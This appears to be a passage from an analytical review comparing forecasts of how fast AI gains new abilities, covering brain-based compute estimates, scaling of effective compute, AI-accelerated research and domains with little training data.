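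Erdil bases his forecast for tasks that AI cannot yet do on the human brain. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^24 by the age of 30. Developers can already match both figures, and on most tasks they can also match the amount of data a person sees. But they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which evolution found with at most 10^45 operations. Developers have used up to about 10^30 so far, and Erdil expects a thousandfold increase by 2030. If they are equally likely to discover such an algorithm at each of the 15 remaining powers of ten, the chance that they do so by 2030 is 3/15, or 20%. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds that the true figure should be higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

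The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that each power of ten is equally likely, which no direct evidence supports. The calculation is more useful for arguing that no cognitive task is permanently out of reach than for predicting dates.

Philosophical Multicore's *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by defending extrapolation. In 2021, AI could not reliably do arithmetic and could write only short snippets of code. By 2026, it was settling old mathematical conjectures and programming without supervision. The post argues that extrapolating correctly from this record means expecting AI to learn things it is now bad at, and that it would be bolder to predict that AI will improve only at what it already does.

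Philosophical Multicore therefore disagrees with Erdil about method. Both reject a fixed list of skills, and Philosophical Multicore accepts that the record does not show which skills will come next or in what order. Its best examples come from programming and mathematics, where text is plentiful and a computer can often check the answer. These examples give less support to its suggestion that robots might outdo the best human electricians by 2029.

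Nobody can yet say which method has the better record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that few forecasts in the field have known outcomes, and that its most influential models have had little independent checking. Erdil's list of failures is instructive, but he chose the examples to support an argument.

### Linear or exponential in compute

How fast AI gains new abilities also depends on what developers get for each increase in computing power. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, with factors of 1.5 from better hardware, 2.5 from more spending and 3 from better algorithms. Abilities would also grow exponentially if they rose in proportion to compute, but only linearly if each new ability took several times as much compute as the last. Genewein and colleagues consider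 either outcome possible, along with anything in between. Benchmark scores have risen increasingly fast in recent years, but they eventually reach a maximum, and some simple scaling laws have broken down.

How fast the range of tasks is expected to grow depends partly on what one counts. In GATE, tenfold more compute adds a fixed number of percentage points to the automated share, so growth is linear until every task is automated. In the solvable model by Nam and colleagues, with a = 0.5, the same increase multiplies the number of skills by 2.5, so skills grow exponentially but much more slowly than compute. The number of possible combinations would grow faster still, but in Jones's model of recipes, the value of the best recipe grows only in proportion to the number of ingredients. A forecast of exponential growth in "capabilities" therefore cannot be tested unless it names the unit.

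Growth could be faster than exponential if AI systems sped up AI research. Tadepalli finds that, with a fixed number of computers and human researchers, this would sustain itself only if AI's efficiency and the range of research tasks it can do both increased quickly enough. If the range widens too slowly, the tasks left to humans will limit the pace of research. Efficiency matters because the same computers have to cover more tasks as the range widens, and would otherwise do less of each.

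With Tadepalli's main estimates, doubling the total research effort so far would shrink the human-only share by a factor of 2.5, far more than acceleration requires. It would also make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, and efficiency was the tighter one in 80%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of such an acceleration, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published estimates. His estimate for the range of tasks relies on the same 96 METR tasks. Regardless of those numbers, a wider range of tasks cannot sustain an acceleration by itself in his model.

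### Domains with little training data

The forecasts diverge most for work that leaves few records to learn from, such as negotiating in person or repairing old buildings.

A threshold model accounts for scarce data only if the forecaster sets a higher compute threshold for tasks with little training data. *GATE* leaves data out, as Epoch AI acknowledges, so in the model AI learns to repair buildings as soon as effective compute reaches the threshold for that task. A forecaster could raise the threshold, but it would then change whenever someone collected more data. Compute alone would no longer be enough to predict the share of tasks automated.

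If h is the share of subtasks an agent has not learned, the subtask model predicts a separate time horizon for each domain. Suppose that 80% of the subtasks in building repair also occur in software projects, and that an agent fails 0.2% of software subtasks and 10% of the other building repair subtasks. Its overall failure rate in building repair is then 2.2% per subtask, and it succeeds half the time on tasks of 32 subtasks, compared with 346 in software. Eliminating failures on the shared subtasks would raise the 32 only to 34, while halving failures on the others would raise it to about 60. Progress in software would therefore improve performance in building repair very little, even though the two domains share most of their subtasks.

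If failures are random slips instead, more attempts would help in any domain where someone can recognise a good result. But good results are often hard to recognise in the same domains that lack data. A bad repair, for example, may go unnoticed for years, whereas a program can test code within seconds.

Ge and colleagues do not divide their model by domain, but because it multiplies base ability by reasoning, it implies that reasoning widens the absolute gap between domains. If base ability gives a horizon of one minute in one domain and an hour in another, and reasoning multiplies both by five, the horizons become five minutes and five hours. The ratio stays the same, but the difference grows from 59 minutes to almost five hours. The gap could widen further, because the reinforcement learning behind reasoning works best where a computer can check the answer.

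Erdil expects AI to reach human level first at tasks where it has much more data than a person and the brain has no especially efficient algorithm. On this view, AI would match people at scientific reasoning before perception and movement, which evolution has refined for far longer. He would expect a shortage of records only to delay AI, since people learn to repair buildings from much less data than a language model is trained on.
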